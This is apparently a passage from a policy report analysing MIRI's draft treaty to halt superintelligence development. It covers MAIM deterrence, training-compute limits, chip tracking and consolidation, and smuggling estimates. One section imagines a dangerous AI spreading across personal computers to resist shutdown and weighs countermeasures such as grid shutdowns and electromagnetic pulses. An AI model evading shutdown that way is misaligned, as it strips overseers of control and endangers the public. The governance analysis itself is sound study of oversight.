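States might restrain each other without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state has reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build ASI whether or not it expects the rival to keep control of it. A rival that kept control could dominate every other state, for instance by locating all their nuclear submarines or building missile defences that made retaliation impossible, and one that lost control would endanger everyone. Other states could covertly spoil training runs and, if that failed, bomb the data centers. Every power would expect this response and so be deterred from trying to build ASI.

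They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to announce how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. They would also keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, but want countries to keep competing in AI. MAIM would therefore allow much more development than a halt.

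David Abecassis, a member of MIRI's governance team, tests the theory in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that speaks only for him. Drawing on research into deterrence, he sets out seven conditions that a threat must meet:

1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a "red line", the point that triggers a response.
2. Others can detect when it crosses the line.
3. They can explain the line clearly in advance.
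4. They are able to carry out the threat.
5. They are willing to carry it out.
6. The harm they threaten outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

Abecassis thinks the biggest problem is the red line that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it where thousands of AIs begin to do AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis thinks this may leave too little time to respond. Companies also automate their research gradually, so there may be no single step that clearly justifies an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would have to judge this through spies. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of attack to demand inspections, but this is circular if states need inspections to know when to attack.

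Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games he took part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He admits that these games are limited evidence. If sabotage can only delay a rival that hopes to dominate the world, the threat may be too weak to deter it. States would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would raise the risk of war.

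Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give automated research months or years to reach ASI, which leaves time to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit lies. Frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even a rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

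The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks, because a whole country would notice if its power grid failed, while a company can automate its research privately and gradually. Cutting off the supply of chips is a more convincing threat, and the two sides nearly agree on it. Abecassis wants to move the red line back to making chips or gathering them in large data centers, which other states can see more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification. MIRI's team also notes that MAIM with more inspections and fewer chips would resemble an off switch.

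They still disagree about how far AI should advance in the meantime. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues add that a state gains little by giving in to the threat, because stopping its own project leaves it about as badly off as losing the project to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can avoid attack by choosing less risky methods, without necessarily stopping altogether. This makes it easier to give in to the threat but also lets capabilities keep rising.

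MIRI's team has three further worries. AI projects would need security that keeps out terrorists but still lets rival states spy on the projects and sabotage them. Each side would repair the weaknesses the other exploited, so sabotage might gradually stop working. And even if the great powers no longer feared each other, they might still rush to build ASI for profit.

### Whether these are the only options

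Two of the four scenarios, Light-Touch and the US National Project, describe who controls AI development inside the United States, while the other two describe how states restrain each other. One scenario from each pair can therefore happen at the same time. For example, American companies could remain in charge while China threatened to sabotage them. MIRI's team recognises this, calls its scenarios illustrative and expects reality to be a mixture.

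Some possibilities get little attention. China mostly reacts to American decisions, and there is no scenario for a Chinese national project. One reader also suggested that countries or coalitions might merge their AI systems. The most important omission is probably an international agreement that lets development continue under supervision. Many people who reject both a race and a halt would choose something like this, but the table has no separate row for it. The team treats it as one possible end to Light-Touch, although a treaty under which two superpowers constantly inspect each other's AI projects would be heavy regulation.

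In April 2026, MIRI still considered the world closest to Light-Touch, since governments left most decisions about AI to the companies. The match was imperfect even in 2025, because the United States already had export controls on AI chips, which also belong to the early stages of a national project. MIRI's prediction that Light-Touch cannot last had not come true after a year, but the team had given no date for its end. An off switch would probably have to start from this mix of company discretion and export controls.

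### What an off switch needs

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a July 2025 workshop paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, lists 35 measures that could help governments halt AI. Which measures matter depends on whether the goal is to stop the training of new models, further training of existing ones or the running of finished ones. The paper also grades the technology's readiness as high if no technical obstacle remains, medium if real-world use would take significant effort, and low if nobody has a working prototype.

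| Purpose | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments; periodic inspections; continuous monitoring of data centers | Moving chips into declared data centers | Chips that report their own location |
| Controlling chip manufacture | Detecting new factories; verifiably closing factories | Restricting equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
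| Controlling the use of chips | Limits on computation; controls at data centers | Limits on capabilities; deciding which data centers to monitor; chips that can only run finished models | Controls built into chips; monitoring by software; controls on consumer computers |
| Watching developers | Mandatory reports; outside testing of models; espionage; whistleblowers | Safety and security inspections; auditors inside companies | Automated auditors |
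| Stopping the spread of AI | Giving only selected users access; limiting open release | Protecting models; protecting research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses |
| Controlling research | Tracking key researchers; instructing AI models not to speed up AI research | Defining and banning dangerous research; monitoring researchers' work | None |

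A measure's technical readiness does not indicate whether states would accept it. Closing a chip factory and spying, for example, are both technically simple. Many of the least ready measures would let people keep using chips under supervision, with less intrusion from inspectors. With 2025 technology, governments could therefore have switched off a data center more easily than checked that its owners were doing only permitted work.

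Barnett and colleagues then examine five plans and which measures each would need. Two are their own, and the others are MAIM, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Plan | Aim | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | Respond to an AI emergency, then halt development | Worldwide monitoring of chips; strict limits on training; bans on some research; security for models and limits on their release; possibly limits on running and retraining existing models |
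| Chip Production Moratorium | Stop the production of new AI chips | Proof that factories have stopped making them; controls on existing chips and on research would help |
| *A Narrow Path* | Prevent ASI for 20 years through national laws and a treaty | Licences based on computation; bans on dangerous abilities such as AI self-improvement; proof of safety from developers |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Prevent AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans | Limits on computation enforced by the chips themselves; greater legal liability |
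| MAIM | Deter dangerous projects through sabotage | Credible threats; export controls; security for models and research secrets |

All five plans require substantial control over chips. Most also need to restrict who can obtain powerful models, because nobody can reliably recall a model once it has spread. Most depend on at least some technology in the "low" column, so Barnett and colleagues want governments to start developing that technology and tracking chips before deciding whether to halt. The gradings are preliminary, and the people who proposed the three outside plans have not necessarily endorsed the gradings.

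### Stopping after an emergency

The Last-minute Wake-up plan is for a world in which leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has caused substantial harm. Barnett and colleagues think that, unfortunately, governments may not consider a halt until there is an emergency.

Governments would first have to find the computers running the dangerous AI, perhaps by tracing its internet address. If it ran in only a few data centers, they could shut those down. They could slow its spread by requiring cloud companies, financial services and online job sites to check that their customers are human, and by urging people not to cooperate with it. Automatic safeguards in stock markets and power grids could keep one failure from causing others.

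An AI that had spread to many personal computers would be much harder to stop. The paper suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons on a vast scale. All of these could do great harm themselves, and Barnett and colleagues don't know whether any would work.

If governments brought the emergency under control, they would start monitoring AI chips worldwide. They might also have to restrict how people run and modify existing models. If dangerous models had already spread widely, or if better methods let them run on little hardware, the controls might have to extend to home computers. Waiting for clear proof of danger would thus lead to the most intrusive form of halt, so even people who dislike government control have a reason to want an off switch early.

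### Stopping the production of chips

The Chip Production Moratorium would take effect much earlier, before anyone has built the hardware that dangerous AI may need. Advanced chips come from a few dozen factories, which are large, expensive and fragile. Rival states could check for themselves that production had stopped, for example with satellite images and measurements of electricity use. They wouldn't need to know what anyone was doing with existing chips, so the plan avoids some of the hardest problems of verification.

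Barnett and colleagues say that, as a last resort, one state might impose the moratorium alone, and they hope the mere possibility of this would encourage rivals to cooperate. They don't explain how a state would do it, but one that doesn't control the factories would presumably have to sabotage or attack them. The plan would then amount to MAIM with the earlier red line that Abecassis recommended.

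The moratorium would leave existing chips in place, and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with them. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades even without controls on those chips or on research. That is hard to reconcile with their warning in the same paper that unmonitored chips become dangerous if algorithms keep improving. They also say the plan works better the sooner it starts, and they cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At a steady pace, computing power in October 2026 would be about four times what it was when the paper appeared. MIRI's draft treaty, published four months after the paper, does not rely only on a limited supply of chips.

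## The limits on training AI models

MIRI's draft treaty limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The limits support a broader promise in Article I, in which member countries agree not to develop or deploy ASI and to stop anyone within their borders from doing so. They also agree not to permit work that would "materially advance" towards ASI. This wording is broad enough to cover a developer who might create ASI by accident.

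Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop ASI development in countries outside the treaty. MIRI made this commitment stronger than the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear powers agree not to help other states get nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed that treaty and North Korea left it, and all four built nuclear weapons. The world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to these countries, but MIRI thinks it cannot risk even one ASI.

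On its own, a ban on ASI would be hard to enforce, because a developer could claim to be building something less dangerous. Article II therefore treats any developer that breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to create ASI, so inspectors only have to establish how much computation it used.

### The three limits

Article IV contains three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calls this the Strict Threshold.
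- Nobody may put more than 10^23 FLOP into further training of an existing model. This is the Strict Post-training Threshold.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, needs approval and must accept monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.

A separate limit applies to existing models because many of them were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. MIRI put the number at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could prevent large changes to them.

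The definition of training covers any process that adjusts a model's numbers. It includes fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Writing better prompts does not count, because it leaves the numbers unchanged. The draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so developers can't lower the total by using a less precise number format.

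The table compares the limits with some well-known models and two existing laws. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and gpt-oss-120B is an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest known training run. It also finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

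| FLOP | What the figure refers to | Size relative to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitored Threshold | One hundredth |
| 10^23 | Strict Post-training Threshold | One tenth |
| 10^24 | Strict Threshold | Equal |
| About 3×10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 3 times |
| About 4×10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 times |
| About 5×10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | 5 times |
| 10^25 | The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk | 10 times |
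| 10^26 | California's SB 53 treats a model as frontier AI | 100 times |
| About 5×10^26 | Grok 4 | 500 times |

A training run at 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, so the ban would affect many more developers than the few companies at the frontier. Frontier models are also moving further above the limit. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, and the trend at the time implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The European and Californian laws give the developers of these models extra duties but let them continue training.

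The European law counts all the computation used to train a model. MIRI's draft sets its limits per run and does not state whether successive runs on the same model count together. Without a rule that counts them together, a developer could split a run that needs approval into several smaller ones that don't.

### A permitted run from start to finish

Suppose a company in Brazil wants to train a translation model with 5×10^22 FLOP. The Brazilian government must first report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would manage the treaty's monitoring. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The agency's staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records what they look at. If they don't get enough access, the agency can refuse the run. The agency also agrees in advance on small changes the company may make during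 training.

Inspectors representing the United States and China then come to the data center. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing before it begins, and either side can demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the agency's list of approved methods. MIRI expects the list to allow methods that existed before the treaty. A newer method would suggest that someone had broken the treaty's ban on research that advances AI. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

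During training, the agency may monitor the run and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order can cover every run of the same kind.

Under Article XIII, the agency can also test the finished model. Its officials might look for dangerous skills in particular fields, or check whether the company chose its training data to help the model automate AI research. Other member countries might receive a summary of the results, but they would not get the model unless its owner agreed. The agency would use the tests to learn how capable a model a given amount of computation can now produce, and so whether the limits are still low enough. It would also watch for new ways of prompting old models, which can improve their performance without further training.

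This procedure gives the United States and China a veto over every mid-sized training run in the member countries, except those the agency exempts. Article IV sets no grounds for refusal and no deadline for a decision, so either government could hold up a foreign competitor's model for commercial reasons. Brazil could start a dispute, but the council that would hear it consists at first of the United States and China. The company must also show its code to inspectors from two foreign governments. The inspectors are not allowed to copy the code but could remember what they read, and MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of its plan.

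### Why the ban starts below existing models

MIRI did not consider the frontier models of late 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, but it still set the ban far below them, mainly because of the same uncertainty that leads it to want an early halt. It compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away, and who should therefore brake hard. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts in 2024, likewise describes it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

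MIRI also wanted to leave room for progress during the one or two years it imagined would pass before the treaty took effect. It cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and it believes the recent trend is faster. At the threefold rate, 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would produce as much ability as 3×10^24 in late 2025, which is roughly what DeepSeek-V3 used. A year later the equivalent would be 9×10^24, more than was used for any of the DeepSeek or OpenAI models in the table. The same limit would therefore allow more capable models with each year that governments take to adopt it.

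Existing models may also be close to dangerous abilities. By late 2025, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI's main aim is to prevent ASI, and it would accept some progress beyond today's frontier if it knew how much was safe. Since it doesn't know, it prefers to keep new models below the frontier.

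Arms control offers precedents for limits below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. MIRI's draft is less strict in one respect, because people could keep using existing models that exceed the limit. While the limit stayed in place, the most capable general-purpose models would probably be ones trained before it took effect.

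MIRI admits that governments would be betting that nobody could train an ASI with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the treaty began. The whitelist would keep newer methods out of monitored runs, but somebody might develop such methods secretly and use them in a run too small to need approval. Governments would therefore also be betting that nobody could train an ASI with 10^22 FLOP, even with secret advances.

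One reader of MIRI's explanation thought it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. Such a low limit would be very impractical to enforce, so the reader wanted a plan that did not depend on it. MIRI's own limit is already harder to enforce than a higher one would be, because inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips working on a run of 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips working on one of 10^24.

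### Why the draft measures computation

MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but a test of the finished model might come too late. It proposes limiting the computation used in training instead, because more computation tends to produce more capable models. Developers can estimate the computation before a run starts, so they are unlikely to cross the limit by accident. Outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

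Companies already forecast how well a large model will perform from the amount of computation that will be used to train it. They train several small models, measure how well each one predicts text it has not seen, and extend the trend to a larger run. They can't use these trends, known as scaling laws, to predict which practical abilities the larger model will have. The trends also hold only if training methods and data quality stay the same, and both have been improving rapidly.

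MIRI thinks it might become possible to predict a model's abilities reliably from the computation used to train it if the treaty's research ban stopped progress in methods and data. Computation would then be a better guide to ability than it is for regulators today.

### Exceptions and quick changes

The Coalition Technical Body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work that its Director-General considers safe. An exception might allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for certain runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China could each veto any exception.

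This exemption is much broader than the one in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, which covered only certain work in biology. But the draft sets no upper limit on the size of an exempt run. To decide whether a very large medical model is safe, the agency would have to predict what the model could do. MIRI chose to measure computation because nobody can make such predictions reliably.

Normally the agency would propose a change to the limits, and either the United States or China could veto it. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change the limits alone and immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The agency could therefore respond quickly to a breakthrough in training methods, but either country could restore the old limits after 30 days by withholding its consent, even if the danger remained.

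### Criticism of compute thresholds

Governments have used computation as a legal threshold since October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, calls the order the first real-world example of such a threshold, though President Trump later revoked it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of these rules, argues that fixed thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere that draws on her work, adds that risk depends on more than a model's abilities and that FLOP is itself a flawed measure.

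An AI model's ability can depend only loosely on the computation used to train it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but in assessments it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This makes it harder for a regulator to single out the most dangerous models by training computation. The difficulty matters less for MIRI's proposal because its limit would almost certainly rule out new training runs on the scale of any of the three.

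A more serious problem for MIRI would be a dangerous model trained below the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes distillation, which saves training computation by training a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the treaty, the large older models would still be available to imitate. The agency could leave distillation off the whitelist, but the whitelist would not apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP. Distillation usually spreads existing abilities, so it would probably do more to give people access to dangerous AI than to bring ASI closer.

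The other technique is fine-tuning, which typically needs less than 1% of the computation used in a model's original training. MIRI's post-training limit equals 1% of the original computation for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, so the draft would allow typical fine-tuning of such a model with approval. The limit is proportionally tighter for larger models, and for Grok 4 it is 0.02% of the original computation.

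Mistakes also have worse consequences under MIRI's draft than under existing laws. A harmless model that falls above the European threshold means extra work for its developer, while MIRI's ban would keep everyone from using it unless the agency granted an exception. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that some researchers who are sympathetic to thresholds want regulators to combine them with tests of what models can do. MIRI's draft does this for the models it allows, but tests can't show that a banned model is harmless, because nobody may train it.

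### Reinforcement learning and longer inference

AI companies increasingly rely on post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, as its effort shifted towards post-training. OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 overall, because its spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

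Developers could not avoid the limits altogether by using reinforcement learning, because the draft counts it as training. But MIRI acknowledges that researchers know less about how computation affects ability in post-training than in the original training, so it is hard to say how much a model could gain within 10^23 FLOP. The draft also does not spell out whether the limit covers the computation a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, before its weights are adjusted. These attempts can take a great deal of computation, and a developer who could classify them as inference would report a much smaller run.

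Inference creates a larger gap in limits on training. A model can often solve harder problems without further training if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and its operator picks the best. *Beyond Training* examines existing thresholds based on training computation and finds that none places any obligation on inference. It concludes that such thresholds help to identify powerful models but cannot govern what happens after training.

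MIRI's draft sets no limit on total inference, although inspectors would monitor the chips. In August 2025, it was not obvious to MIRI that existing models could substantially help create artificial superintelligence, however people ran them. MIRI concedes that the trend towards longer inference may be an early sign that AI development will depend less on large training runs.

Longer inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The training limits would not stop people from getting more out of old models, so how well the limits work depends partly on how capable those models are when the treaty takes effect.

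## Finding AI chips and moving them into monitored facilities

Inspectors can enforce limits on training only if they know where the chips are. Article V of MIRI's draft treaty therefore requires member countries to find every sizeable group of AI chips and keep it in a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body. Article VI covers new chips, starting at the factory. An appendix describes how governments might search for existing chips.

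### The 16-chip limit

A country must declare every "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, if the chips sit in the same place, work on a job together, or have links between machines that total more than 25 gigabits per second. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. NVIDIA's H100s often come in servers of eight, so an owner could keep two such servers, but a third in the same building would make all three a covered cluster.

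Consumer hardware might count too. A gaming hall would reach the limit with somewhere between 50 and 160 PCs if inspectors treated their graphics cards as AI chips. MIRI leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet.

MIRI justifies the number 16 partly by how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2×10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, a compact number format that suits AI training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and MIRI assumes that they work at 50% of their top speed, which is realistic but on the optimistic side. Sixteen chips would then perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second. Dividing each limit by this speed gives these times:

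| Limit on training | Computation | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs need approval | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | 15 days |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 146 days |
| Ban on training new models | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 4 years |

The cluster limit is a reasonable barrier against training a large new model in secret, because few people would spend two years training a model that would already have been unremarkable in 2025. It does much less to stop people from modifying an existing model. Somebody could download a powerful open model and train it on 16 undeclared chips. After a week they would need permission to continue, and after 73 days they would have broken the ban on large modifications, but no inspector would be there to notice. MIRI concedes that people could pass the lowest limit this way and thinks small-scale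 training probably poses minimal risk. Its calculations cover the limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but leave out the limit on modifications between them, where the cluster limit gives the least protection for its size.

Several owners could also pool their chips. Ten clusters of 16 chips at separate addresses would cost about $5 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, if the owners could train over ordinary internet connections without losing much speed. This would be illegal, because chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, but each site would look lawful on its own.

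In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a stricter limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, or about one standard server, which would double the times in the table. In its notes on the draft, MIRI mentions eight H100-equivalents as a possible later revision, but it settled on 16 partly because lower limits are increasingly hard to enforce.

### Rounding up existing chips

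Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must give the agency a register of its covered clusters, listing the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wants to move chips must give 14 days' notice and wait for the agency's approval. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so that nobody can declare chips broken and then secretly repair them.

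The appendix proposes that governments start with the largest clusters, which can train models fastest and are easiest to find. The table lists the proposed deadlines and the tools MIRI rates as very useful to a government searching its own territory.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Most useful tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | Under 28 hours | Mandatory reports; sales records; satellite and aerial images; inspections; interviews |
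| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours to 12 days | Mandatory reports; sales records; inspections; interviews |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 days to 4 months | Mandatory reports; inspections; interviews; compensation; sting operations; watching the black market |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 4 months to 2 years | Mandatory reports; compensation; sting operations; watching the black market |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its row could finish a banned run that began when the treaty took effect. Larger clusters in the same row could finish before the deadline. For example, a cluster of 9,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 31 hours, but the authorities would have until day 10 to find it.

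Before the treaty took effect, governments would track clusters of more than 1,000 chips, prepare secure buildings and train staff. On day 1, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest data centers to stop anyone from smuggling chips out, while aircraft watched for suspicious activity. Over the next nine days, domestic authorities would go through the sales records of server companies and interview the people who build and maintain data centers. Foreign inspectors would visit any site with unusually high electricity use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, in case somebody had converted one into a data center. By day 100, inspectors would be accompanying shipments of chips from smaller sites. Officials looking for the smallest clusters might pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips.

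Foreign governments would have fewer tools than domestic ones. They could not run sting operations in another country without violating its sovereignty, and a government hiding its own chips would not give them honest reports. MIRI expects them to rely more on electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence and samples of sales records. If a site still looked suspicious, they could request a challenge inspection.

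Most AI chips are in a few very large data centers, so inspectors could be monitoring most of the world's AI computing power within days, though most clusters would take much longer to register.

The appendix conflicts with Article V, however. The article requires members to locate and consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days, while the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, so a country that used the full two years would break the treaty. Under the appendix, owners should have reported all covered clusters by day 100, so the remaining time may be meant for finding owners who failed to report, but the article makes no exception for them. MIRI's notes on Article V include a third possible timetable, which gives countries 10 days to deal with clusters of over 100,000 chips and another 30 for those over 10,000. MIRI warns that any phased approach gives states more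 chances to hide chips. Negotiators would have to choose one schedule, because a rival could read a missed deadline as cheating.

### What happens to the owners

Governments would not need to take ownership of chips. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it is, once it had cameras, seals and guards. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move. A university with 64 H100s, for instance, would send them to a monitored facility and use them over the internet, as cloud customers do. It would still own the chips but would lose physical control of them and depend on the facility's operator and the agency for access. The appendix has no general rule for clusters between these sizes, except that chips must leave any building that nobody can properly secure.

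Moving the chips reduces the number of places that inspectors have to watch. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that can draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about the power needed for 100 H100s. Many of these contain few AI chips or none, but permanent inspections at even a tenth of them would be a larger job than nuclear inspectors have now.

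To get owners to cooperate, governments could buy their chips or offer cheap electricity at the monitored sites. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and have them destroyed. MIRI suggests that the US government could use eminent domain, its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes in return for fair compensation.

Consolidation might be temporary. MIRI cites an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build security features that let inspectors monitor chips remotely even if a capable state tried to defeat those features. Once governments had installed them, the chips would no longer have to be in declared facilities.

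### From the factory to a declared site

Most advanced AI chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, so new chips are easier to track than old ones. MIRI says most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support. The plants print the circuits with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to it and feeds it data quickly. Three companies make this memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the processor and the memory.

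*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of weak points in the AI supply chain, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing at 92% and attributes about 86% of AI accelerators to a single company. The 86% figure seems too high as a share of computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips (TPUs) provide nearly a fifth of the world's total. The difference matters little for monitoring as long as the same few factories make the competing designs.

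Under Article VI, monitoring begins when the processor and memory are manufactured and continues through packaging, testing, server assembly, sale and shipment, until the server reaches a declared site. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips made in the same factory by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. A factory must stop making AI chips whenever the agency cannot track its output. The Executive Council may also cap worldwide production so that no country can stockpile chips before leaving the treaty.

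Taiwan is a delicate case because the treaty would depend on chip factories there, and China claims Taiwan as its own. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Sales rules depend on the product and on whether the buyer is inside the treaty:

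| Product | Sales within and between member countries | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally allowed, and tracked | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Allowed only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, and machines for making them | Unrestricted | Allowed only with the agency's authorisation and tracking |

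MIRI is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips because chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a country could join the treaty, build factories, then leave and keep making chips for many years. The rule in the last row would give the coalition a great deal of leverage. Chip makers introduced 28-nanometre technology around 2011, so the rule covers the processors in current phones and laptops. A country that refused to join would need the coalition's permission to import much of what its ordinary electronics industry uses. It could still rent AI chips in member countries through the cloud, where inspectors would monitor them, but MIRI says the coalition could also cut off this access.

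The United States and China would each give something up. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years. The think tank IFP estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China that year. Under Article VI, the United States would normally have to let China buy chips, but only for monitored sites. China would have to accept an American veto over the machines it needs for its own chip industry. It would get the same veto, and could stop ASML from equipping a new plant in the United States. If both countries used their vetoes freely, they would freeze the present distribution of factories, which would suit the United States and its partners much better than China.

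### How many chips could stay hidden

At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of them. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. American officials could account for most of the world's AI computing power by questioning these five companies. They would still have to ask where the chips were, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers ownership but not location.

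The remaining chips are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, researchers could attribute 15.7 million to a particular company. Chinese buyers have another 1.1 million, and the other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They have no reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since Koopmanschap helped write another proposal for an international pause.

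Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. MIRI guesses that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In a working paper for the think tank CNAS (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power. MIRI's guess is broadly consistent with Epoch's estimate, although its upper end may be too low.

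Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China.

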